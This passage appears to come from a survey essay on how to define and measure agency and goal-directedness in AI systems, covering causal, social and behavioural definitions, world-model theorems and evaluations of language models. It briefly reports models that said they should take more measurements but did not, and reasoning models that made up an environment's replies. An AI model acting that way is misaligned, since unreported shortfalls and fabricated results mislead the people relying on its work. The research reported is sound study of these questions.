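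Physicists also measure speed relative to a frame, but they have exact rules for converting speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet defined reference frames mathematically or proved their main claim. In the thermometer example, though, the first modeller can already convert to the second modeller's P(T) by summing over all possible blueprints. The second modeller can't convert back, because many combinations of blueprints and workshops would produce the same thermometers.

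On this view, an experiment's result is evidence of agency only together with a stated frame. Abel and colleagues do not settle how to choose a frame. They suggest developing Dennett's idea that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful, perhaps by preferring frames that predict or explain more.

### Agency as a social status

Some sociologists and anthropologists deny that we can find agency by examining a system. Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, argue that agency is a social status, or "a socially granted license to issue actions". Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, agree and add that whether something is an agent can vary with the observer and the legal or social setting. They think researchers should study when people start treating a machine as an agent.

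Timaite and Castelle borrow a distinction from linguistic anthropology between flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and foresee how others will react. Accountability means that other people praise or blame one's behaviour, recognise one's right to act, or impose duties. They used this distinction to compare six definitions of agents from 1990s artificial intelligence research. All six included control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any kind of accountability. The causal definition also leaves out accountability, since it refers only to policies and their effects.

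The evidence for the social account therefore comes from how people behave towards a system. Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users whether they would blame an AI system for a failure, whether they consider it answerable for what it did, and whether they would give it a present and expect one back. Language can also provide evidence, as in Samoan, where grammar can show whether a speaker regards someone as an agent.

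Timaite and Castelle cite an experiment in which some users of a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others didn't. Under the causal definition, at least some of them were mistaken, unless they had different variables or timescales in mind. Under the social account, their disagreement is a finding about the chatbot's status.

The causal verdict on whether something is an agent can differ from its social status. Timaite and Castelle point out that California has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate. Revoking a permit changes a car's social status, but its software may stay the same, in which case no experiment on its policy would reveal a difference. The river that changes course around an island passes the causal tests, although nobody would hold it accountable for a promise.

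I think the two accounts mostly answer different questions, but they overlap on blame. Timaite and Castelle suggested in 2025 that blaming an AI system might seem strange or pointless because models at the time couldn't keep learning. One reason to blame people is to change what they do next, which works only if their policy can adapt. So people's willingness to hold something accountable may depend partly on its ability to adapt, which is the property the causal definition describes.

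When a system can't adapt, people may look for someone who can. Timaite and Castelle cite research suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable. The causal definition is useful here because it also moves agency from the finished thermostat back to its designers.

Timaite and Castelle worry that companies could avoid blame by persuading the public that their products are agents. The second thermometer modeller shows how a choice of variables could have this effect by accident. He left the blueprint off his list, so the thermometer was labelled the decision instead. A company could likewise leave out its staff's choices when describing its product. Algorithm 2 wouldn't reveal the omission, but anyone who added those choices to the list could trace the decision back to the staff.

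## Adaptation inside trained systems

A frozen policy can't adopt a new rule, which is why Kenton and colleagues usually attribute agency to the training process instead. But a frozen system can still act differently when it receives new information. Suppose a language model writes code, and the makers of a software library reverse the meaning of one command. Given the release notes, the model might use the command the other way round, although its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. To do this correctly, it needs information about what the command does and what else depends on it. Recent theorems set a lower limit on how much information a system needs to adapt in this way.

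### Being told and finding out

Without the release notes, the model could still run the command and look at the result. This is harder, because a system that isn't told what has changed has to detect that something is wrong and trace the cause, as well as work out the consequences.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies the easier case, in which the agent learns which change has occurred, written σ, and acts on a rule π(d | observations, σ). The function π never changes, but it contains a separate decision rule for each σ. One of the paper's examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. She can't make random decisions to see what happens, so she has to rely on what she already knows about how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

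An agent that copes with unannounced changes would also cope with announced ones, because it could ignore the announcement. It therefore needs at least the knowledge required to cope with announced changes.

### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt describe the world as a causal graph together with the probability of each variable given its parents. The agent makes one decision, may observe some of the variables, and has one utility. They consider local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone. Putting the cheese on the right is a local intervention, and so is moving it to whichever side it wasn't on. A mixture of local interventions applies one with some probability and another otherwise.

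They measure performance by regret, δ, which is how far the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. They prove three results:

- If we know the optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, we can work out the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables upstream of the utility.
- If the agent's regret is never more than δ, we can work out an approximate model. For small δ, the error grows in proportion to δ, and some weak arrows may be missing.
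- Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

The results assume that the task is unmediated, meaning that the agent's decision doesn't affect any other variable that affects its utility. Diagnosing a patient from a scan usually satisfies this, but moving a robot around a room doesn't. The results also assume that the best policy depends on the probabilities, since otherwise the agent could use one policy everywhere without knowing them. The theorems cover "almost all" worlds. The exceptions are worlds with finely balanced numbers, as when a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but never its average.

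The mouse world as we have drawn it breaks the first of these assumptions, because the mouse's choice affects its utility through its position. We can make the task unmediated if we leave out the position and use two other variables, whether the ice is slippery tonight and where the cheese is. The mouse's choice affects neither, and together with the choice they determine whether the mouse gets the cheese.

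Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that agents that adapt to such shifts must learn the causal model of their environment, even when their actions change that environment, as when a factory robot moves things and transforms products. They also give conditions under which one such agent's policies are enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

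### Reading the mouse's model from its choices

The proof finds the point at which an agent changes its mind. In the original mouse world, going right succeeds with probability 0.70 and going left with probability 0.30. We tell the mouse that, with probability k, we will replace tonight's game with one where the ice isn't slippery and the cheese is on the left. In that game, only going left pays 1. The mouse's expected utilities are now

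right: 0.7(1 − k)

left: 0.3(1 − k) + k

Going right and going left are equally good when 0.4(1 − k) = k, so k = 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. An optimal mouse goes right when k is below this value and left when k is above it. An experimenter who sees the mouse switch at this value can calculate the advantage of going right in the original game, which is k/(1 − k) = 0.4.

This doesn't yet tell her the probabilities. If the mouse kept its grip 90% of the time and the cheese were on the right 75% of the time, the advantage would also be 0.4. She can separate the two by fixing one variable and finding the switching point again:

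| What she fixes in the original game | Advantage of going right | Switching point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.29 |
| Cheese on the right | 0.5 | 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33 |
| Ice not slippery | 0.8 | 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.44 |

With the cheese on the right, the advantage is 2p − 1 = 0.5, so p = 0.75. With good grip, the advantage is 2q − 1 = 0.8, so q = 0.9. She has now learned p and q, which describe how the room works, without looking at the ice or the cheese.

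We can also learn from the mouse's choices which variable affects which. Suppose the floor is tilted again, so the cheese usually slides left on slippery nights, and we tell the mouse that tonight will be slippery. The mouse should go left on a level floor but right on the tilted one, so it can choose correctly on both only if it knows whether the ice affects the cheese.

To check for influence in the other direction, we announce that the cheese will be on the right, and then that it will be on the left. The switching point shows that the ice is slippery a quarter of the time in both cases, so the cheese doesn't affect the ice. Someone who only watched the room every night would see that slippery ice and cheese on the left tend to occur together, but not which one causes the other.

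We can learn slightly less from the behavior of a slightly imperfect mouse. When we replace the game with probability k, going right has an advantage of 0.4 − 1.4k. A mouse that tolerates a regret of 0.02 might choose either side when k is between 0.27 and 0.30. If it switches in that range, we would estimate the original advantage at between 0.37 and 0.43. If it tolerates a regret of 0.04, the estimate could be from 0.35 to 0.46, so doubling the regret roughly doubles the possible error.

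Richens and Everitt turned the proof into a program and measured how well it recovered the graph and the probabilities at different levels of regret. They tested it on 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with two hidden variables and a choice between two actions. The program used only the agent's decisions, the list of variables and the utility function.

### How far the theorem applies to agents

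An agent can pass Kenton and colleagues' tests with much less knowledge than this. In the sixteen combinations of ice and cheese, we fixed in advance whether the mouse would slip and where the cheese would be, so the mouse didn't need to know that the ice normally grips 75% of the time. It would need that number only to switch at the right value of k. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes will reveal some causal knowledge, but not the complete model.

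The theorem also doesn't cover how the knowledge got into the system. The maker of the clever wind-up toy could work out all the switching points and build them in. We could then recover p and q from the toy's choices, although the maker did the learning. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that we can derive either from the other. The toy doesn't have to use anything like a map of the room when it chooses.

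Rewarding a system for adapting also doesn't guarantee that it will learn to. If its training data contain only the nightly positions of the ice and the cheese, with no outside interventions, the data generally don't determine which affects which. A larger network or more records of the same kind wouldn't solve this.

### New goals in an unchanged world

Training often gives a system many tasks in one environment rather than one task in many environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar theorem for this case in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in. They recover the transition probabilities P from the agent's policy, where P gives the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

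The goals are sequences of smaller goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in the sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, on every goal up to depth n. (Here δ is a relative failure rate, not a loss of utility.) The error in each recovered probability is then at most

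√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with P = 0.75, like the mouse's chance of keeping its grip, the formula gives:

| Depth of goals | Largest error if the agent is optimal | Largest error if it succeeds half as often |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.001, the permitted error at depth 101 is more than four times the probability, so the agent could leave such events out of its model.

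The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent switches from one goal to the other. Suppose a robot mouse tries to step right from the middle square 20 times, walking back after each try. We offer it two goals: to land on the right at most r times, or more than r times. Its first move shows which goal it has chosen. If it keeps its grip 75% of the time, an optimal robot chooses "more than r" when r is 14 and "at most r" when r is 15. From this switch, we can infer that its grip holds between about 72% and 77% of the time.

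A robot that only pursued immediate goals wouldn't need to know how often its grip holds. If we asked it to be on the right after its next step, it would step right whether its grip held 60% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't derive useful bounds on the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent with only immediate goals.

They also tested a simpler version of their algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records let them succeed at deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee was useless for them. Even so, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent still performed well on average.

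The 2025 result yields a predictive model, which is weaker than the causal model of the 2024 result. If the room with the tilted floor stayed unchanged, a robot could pursue any goal there knowing that slippery ice and cheese on the left tend to occur together. If someone salted the ice, the robot would also need to know whether the salt would keep the cheese from sliding. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

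A frozen policy can contain an accurate model of the world without counting as an agent under the causal definition. The algorithm uses only the robot's policy, so it would still return 75% if we polished the ice so that the robot slipped most of the time. The robot would pursue every new goal as if the floor hadn't changed. The theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the robot uses it to plan.

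### Functional agency

A language model's policy can respond to much more than a choice of goal, since anyone can describe a change to it in words. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, use Kenton and colleagues' definition as the basis for a broader notion that covers such systems. A system has what they call functional agency if it meets three conditions:

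- Action generation: it uses information from its environment to produce actions directed at an objective.
- Outcome model: it can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
- Adaptation: when that relationship changes, it changes its behaviour in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

Each condition comes in degrees. For outcome models, the scale runs from correlations, through the effects of actions, to what would have happened if one had acted differently. Miehling and colleagues rate several systems:

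| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the current temperature | None | None |
| Robotic gripper | Uses an estimate of the object's position | Effects of its movements | Updates its policy after successes and failures |
| Language model | Uses the conversation so far | Correlations between prompts and responses | Adjusts to the context with fixed weights |
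| Human | Uses flexible knowledge and beliefs | Imagined alternatives | Can change how they learn |

The causal definition doesn't require an outcome model. A bandit algorithm can learn which arm gives more reward by keeping a running score for each, without representing why. But Richens and Everitt proved that a system that adapts well enough to enough changes must contain a causal model. So if language models had only correlations, as Miehling and colleagues suggest, they would fail to adapt to some changes even when told what had changed.

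The ratings are judgements about language models in general, not measurements. Language models connected to software tools clearly meet the action-generation condition, since they issue commands and choose the next one based on the reply. Experiments are needed to determine whether they have an outcome model and whether their choices adapt when outcomes change.

### What language models retain about actions

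In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study what information a system retains about the effects of actions after it stops learning. For each action, they ask what it affects, in which circumstances, to what value and after what delay. Two systems can choose the same actions and earn the same rewards but retain different information about these effects.

One experiment used a probe, a small program trained to read such answers from a network's internal activity, on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, with the model's weights frozen. The probe's balanced accuracy, which gives each type of answer equal weight, was 0.958 for the mechanisms in the original setting but only 0.583 when the delays between actions and effects changed. A separate memory, which recorded an effect only after comparing what happened with and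 without the action, scored 1.000.

This is some evidence of an outcome model that doesn't keep up with change, at least in this small network. But a probe measures what a researcher can read out of a network, not what the network does. The network might choose correctly using information the probe missed, or it might not use the information the probe found. Richens and colleagues also point out that the knowledge may lie partly in the trained probe.

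The same team also studied TD-MPC2, a control system that plans with a learned model of its surroundings. After a change to the system it was controlling, its model correctly predicted the direction of the changed effects of actions only 5.7% of the time. The team added an updating procedure that raised this to 94.8% using five examples for each actuator, without worsening the predictions that were still correct.

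Records of other people's actions can also mislead a language model about what its own actions would do. Suppose staff at an online shop mark an order as paid only after the bank confirms the payment, and the warehouse ships only after the same confirmation. In the shop's records, orders marked as paid nearly always ship. But if a model marks an unpaid order as paid, the order won't ship. Song and Cai (2027) prove in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that more records of this kind can't remove such an error, because a hidden cause (here, the bank's confirmation) affects both the action and the result.

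Song and Cai built a system that tests how the parts of a larger system respond to actions and gives the resulting causal structure to language model agents. They report that the agents planned better, most clearly when using structured software tools. In conversations and stories, the information helped when it was presented in a way that made its implications for the decision clear. These results suggest that models can use information about consequences when someone supplies it. They provide less evidence about whether a model would discover on its own that the consequences had changed.

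### Testing whether choices follow

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Ward, MacDermott and others, came closer to testing the choices themselves. Its definition of intention compares what a system does with what it would do if the outcome were guaranteed. If the mouse knew it would get the cheese whichever way it went, and going left were slightly easier, a mouse that had been going right to get the cheese would go left. A mouse that just liked the right-hand side would probably keep going there. Ward and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning agents and to language models that have since been replaced by much more capable ones.

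Describing a change in writing tests only how a system responds to being told about it. To test whether a language model can discover a change, we could turn the mouse world into a text game. The model chooses left or right, reads whether it got the cheese, and chooses again. After 50 rounds, we move the cheese to the other side without telling the model, which swaps the two choices' success rates of 70% and 30%. A player that tries each side about eleven times should be able to detect the change, so the test fits in one conversation.

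Comparing four versions of the game would separate the two abilities:

| Message to the model | Results visible | What a change of choice would show |
|---|---|---|
| "The cheese has moved" (true) | No | It responds to being told |
| None | Yes | It discovers the change |
| "The cheese has moved" (false) | Yes | It first trusts the message, and a return to its old choice shows that it checks the message against the results |
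| None | No | Its choices drift without any reason |

As with the mouse that learns, whether success would make the model an agent depends on how we divide its history into episodes. Treating each move as an episode fits this experiment better than treating the whole conversation as one, because we change the game between moves and want to know what happens afterwards. Either way, the adaptation ends with the conversation unless the model saves notes it can read in the next one.

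To pass the second test for a terminal edge, the model would also have to stop responding when its choice no longer mattered. We could tell it that a belt will determine where the mouse ends up, and then move the cheese. A model that still named the side with the cheese would fail, as the hungry mouse did. This might happen only because mice usually go towards cheese in the stories in its training data, so it would be better to replace the mouse and cheese with unfamiliar symbols.

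The switching point would be a more precise measure. If we told the model all the probabilities, it could calculate that it should switch at k = 0.29, but this would show only that it can use a model of the game we supplied. If it instead learned the game by playing 100 rounds, and we then announced different values of k, its switching point would show how well it had estimated the advantage of going right.

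## Definitions that use behaviour alone

The text game works because we can move the cheese whenever we like. For many systems, we can't make such changes and have only a record of what they did. Several researchers have tried to define agency, or something close to it, without intervening on mechanisms. Their definitions can count a frozen policy as an agent, and most give a degree of agency instead of a yes or no. They work poorly for systems that do the right thing by accident.

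### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer considers two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device simply maps what it senses to what it does. An agent tries to maximise some utility, with occasional mistakes. The observer starts by treating the two as equally likely and then applies Bayes' rule:

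P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over agents with various goals, and M_d is the same average over various devices.

A system is a better candidate for an agent when a goal describes its behaviour more simply than a mechanism does. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics describes it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network has fixed weights and picks moves in the game of Go by reacting to the current board, without searching ahead. It is still a good candidate for an agent, because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

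Orseau and colleagues tested the method on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They considered four goals, one for each balloon. Their devices chose each step from the last step and the kind of cell ahead. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
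|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Switches from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

In the second row, the gap of 6.85 means the path is about 940 times more likely under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Neither explanation fits the random path well, and the observer ends up 92% confident that a device produced it.

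The result in the fifth row depends on letting agents change their goals. If every agent has to keep one goal, the agent's score worsens from 30.30 to 92.14 and the device scores better. The result in the fourth row might also change if the observer considered staying close to walls in addition to the four goals.

Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal observer who considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. But we can write any agent as a device by adding a fixed-length program that works out what an agent with its goal would do, so the device description is never much longer than the agent description. If the observer also penalises slow programs, the time spent planning counts against devices but not against agents, and almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest offsetting this with a larger penalty on complicated goals. They accept that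 the final probability is subjective, since it depends on what the observer already believes.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines a system's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better than chance we can predict its decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular utility. This definition doesn't use the comparison with devices.

To calculate it, we need to know what an imperfect pursuer of that utility would do. For each level of expected utility, we take the most random policy that reaches it, because any other policy would build in extra assumptions. When there is one decision, this policy chooses action d with probability

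P_β(d) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d)

The number β measures how rational the policy is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. MEG is the score of the β that predicts the system best:

MEG = max_β E[log P_β(D | observations) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and the average is over what the system really does. If there are several decisions, we add up their contributions.

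Suppose a mouse sees the cheese and walks towards it 80% of the time on a floor that isn't slippery. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction uses β = ln 2, which gives the better action a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. Using logarithms to base 2,

MEG = 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 1 = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits

This is 1 − H(0.8), where H is the entropy of the choice (the paper uses natural logarithms and gets 0.19). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, which means the goal makes each choice twice as likely as it would be by chance. A mouse that chooses at random with equal probability scores 0. Doubling the payoffs halves the best β but does not change the score.

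A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions the option of giving such a mouse a negative score but keeps the simpler version.

If we don't know the utility, we can search for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. We have to restrict the search, because a utility that rewards a system for whatever it does would predict any deterministic policy perfectly. MEG lets us choose which variables the utility may depend on, so we can leave out the system's own actions.

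The search can't always distinguish means from ends. One of the paper's theorems implies that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through another variable, the agent must be at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the target. In the original mouse world, the mouse's score for its position is therefore at least as high as its score for the cheese. The adaptation test can distinguish the two.

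For longer tasks, the researchers adjust β step by step, raising it if the system earns more than the predicted policy and lowering it if the system earns less. They tried this in a small grid where the agent has to reach the far corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As the policy's share of random actions rose from 10% to 50%, its score for the real reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20.

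A second experiment extended the goal region from length one to length four. The optimal policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But a search for the best-fitting utility gave scores that stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal region, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the real goal did. With the smallest region, the search scored 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the real reward, because it can get stuck before finding the best utility.

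### Beliefs inside a machine

The definition in Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) uses more than behaviour, because it assumes we know how a system works inside. But it doesn't require interventions either, and Biehl and Virgo point out that, unlike Kenton and colleagues' definition, it ignores how the system was created.

They consider a machine whose internal state m changes with each input and determines its output. They then ask whether we can interpret the machine as solving a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, an agent receives signals about a hidden state and earns rewards that depend on that state and on its actions. The interpretation assigns a belief ψ(m) to each internal state, where a belief is a probability for each possible hidden state. It has to meet two conditions:

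- After each input, the belief assigned to the new internal state is the one that Bayes' rule gives.
- The output is always the best action for the current belief, so ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)), where ω gives the machine's output and π* is the optimal policy.

Their example is a machine for a problem that Sondik published in 1978. Its internal state, m, is a number between 0 and 1, which we interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. Suppose m = 0. The machine outputs action 1, after which the two hidden states are equally likely. It then receives a signal that has probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 is now 1/4, and the machine's formula also sets m to 0.25. This is above the threshold of 0.1188, so the machine outputs action 2, the optimal choice.

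The beliefs must be consistent but need not be true. A frozen robot mouse that acts as if the cheese were on the right can still meet the definition after we move the cheese. Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the POMDP together an agent, so the same machine can be part of several agents.

Without further limits, the definition includes far too much. The following construction, which isn't in their paper, works for any deterministic machine. Let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's internal state, and let the reward be 1 for whatever the machine does in that state and 0 for anything else. Under this interpretation, the machine always knows the hidden state and takes the best action, so the wind-up toy solves the problem of rolling right. A successful interpretation is informative only if we limit which decision problems we accept, just as MEG has to exclude utilities that depend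 on the system's own actions.

### Luck, single choices and learning

We can apply these definitions to cases from earlier sections. The calculations are new and use the simplest possible versions of the published formulas.

Suppose a rock happens to block a pipe, and rocks come in eight sizes, only one of which fits. A device that is equally likely to have any size has this one with probability 1/8. For an agent that wants to block the pipe, the probability is 1/2, averaged over every possible rate of mistakes. The observer therefore assigns a probability of 0.8 to the rock being an agent. If the observer instead considers eight equally likely goals, one for each size, that probability falls to 0.5. The rock's MEG is 3 bits, the maximum for a choice among eight sizes, and a purpose-built plug gets the same score.

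Looking at more cases can reveal this kind of luck. If rocks of all sizes are equally likely to roll into the pipe, and we treat that spread as the policy, MEG falls to 0. But the wind-up toy rolls right every night, so watching it for longer doesn't reveal the luck.

Next, suppose a mouse that can't smell the cheese goes right once, with the cheese usually on the right. The device and agent formulas both give 1/2, so the observer learns nothing. More nights make no difference. If the mouse goes right on k of T nights, both formulas give

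1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k))

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k nights out of T. The probability that the mouse is an agent stays at 0.5 for ever, and the same goes for the toy. MEG can be as high as 1 bit here, but it would be equally high for any utility that distinguishes the two sides, including a dislike of the left-hand wall.

A system's behaviour gives more evidence of whether it is an agent when the system observes something. For example, a robot mouse might have a frozen policy of heading for the smell of cheese. We watch it for ten nights with the cheese on one side and ten with it on the other. If the robot is a device, its response to each smell has to be learned separately, and the record has a probability of 1/121. The agent explanation covers both responses with one goal and gives the record a probability of 1/21, so the robot is an agent with probability 0.85.

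Finally, suppose a mouse can't smell and has to learn where the cheese is. It tries both sides equally for 20 nights and then goes right for 80, so it goes right 90% of the time. Its MEG is 1 − H(0.9) = 0.53 bits, while the wind-up toy, which didn't have to learn anything, scores 1 bit. For Biehl and Virgo, the mouse solves the problem of finding the cheese only if it updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, which excludes a bandit algorithm that keeps a rough running score.

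| System | Probability of being an agent | MEG (bits) | Solves a decision problem | Policy would adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that fits the pipe | 0.8 | 3 | Yes, trivially | No |
| Mouse that goes right once | 0.5 | 1 | Yes, trivially | Yes |
| Frozen robot that follows the smell | 0.85 | 1 | Yes | No, though its training would |
| Mouse that learns to go right | 0.5 | 0.53 | Only if it follows Bayes' rule | Yes |

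The two systems that would adapt get the lowest probabilities of being agents, but all of these records come from a single setting. The formulas can distinguish the mouse from the toy when the setting changes. Suppose that the mouse goes right for five nights while the cheese is usually on the right, learns that we have moved it, and then goes left for five nights. The agent explanation is now C(10, 5) = 252 times better than the explanation that the mouse is a device with no observations, so the mouse is an agent with probability 0.996. If the toy goes right on all ten nights, its probability is 0.004. MEG also separates them. If we score all ten nights together and treat the cheese's usual side as known, the mouse gets 1 bit and the toy gets 0.

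The problem of luck comes mostly from the record rather than the formulas. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where we measure it, and suggests that measuring behaviour under interventions might fix this, which would bring MEG close to the adaptation test. MEG improves on the earlier method by not needing prior probabilities for agents and devices. But someone still has to choose which utilities to consider, and a single binary choice still can't provide more than 1 bit.

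MEG also has an advantage over the procedure of Kenton and colleagues, whose second test excluded the Q-learner that kept learning from actions it hadn't chosen. MEG gives that Q-learner a high score in its ordinary environment and 0 only when its actions have no effect. But MEG doesn't exclude the river that changes course around an island. In the two cases where one channel is steeper, the river always ends up in the faster channel, so its score over those cases is the full 1 bit.

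### How hard language models try

A system can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, so a low score on any of these measures doesn't show that it wasn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has for the goal it has been given:

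GD = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

Here "actual" is the model's average performance, "random" is the performance of random actions, and "achievable" is the performance the model could reach by fully using its abilities. A weak model can therefore score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. When there are five blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring ability would let it build towers averaging 17 cm, but its towers average only 16 cm, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

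To find out how well each model could do the task, Everitt and colleagues tested it on the parts separately. They asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which the model made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Three other tasks used the same approach. In the first, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The third combined measuring, planning and building.

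They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, but even these two seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, though the gap was within the margin of error. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

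Goal-directedness differed from performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The ranking of the models was roughly the same on all four tasks and, except for the Gemini models, similar on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

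Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the rankings are out of date. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies. The method assumes that models use more of their ability on small tasks than on large ones. If a model did not use its full ability even when measuring a single block, the researchers would underestimate what it could achieve, and its score would be too high.

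None of these tasks changes what the model's actions do, so they don't test adaptation. Varying the accuracy of the measurements would be an easy way to add such a test. A model that measures in order to build a tall tower should take one measurement per block when measurements are exact and several when they are noisy. If it took the same number in both cases, it would probably be following a habit.

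In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing adaptation. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small OpenAI model, to find its way to a goal square on fully visible grids of different sizes. The model chose an optimal step 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

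They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key 67% of the time.

Removing the door resembles the first test for a terminal edge, because it cuts the key off from its effects. A model that pursued the key only as a means should stop pursuing it. GPT-OSS-20B mostly stopped, but not entirely. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from its training data that picking up keys leads to progress in games. If so, the remaining pursuit could be a habit like the hungry mouse's, or keys might be a weak terminal goal for the model. Making the key harder to reach would help to distinguish these two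 explanations.

They also looked inside the model, much as Biehl and Virgo's definition requires. They trained a small network to decode the grid from the model's internal activity, and it got about 70% of the cells right. The decoded map was imprecise, but it usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On this map, 82.5% of the model's steps were optimal, as were 58% of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid. This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

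I think this is weaker evidence than it looks. Often two of the four possible steps are optimal, so some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's steps better than the decoded map did, at about 87%. When Arghal and colleagues changed the internal activity at single layers where they had read the map, the model's choices didn't change. Only changing all the layers at once had any effect, and they say a causal link between the map and the behaviour remains to be shown.

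### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. They mainly criticise MEG, using variations on the mouse example.

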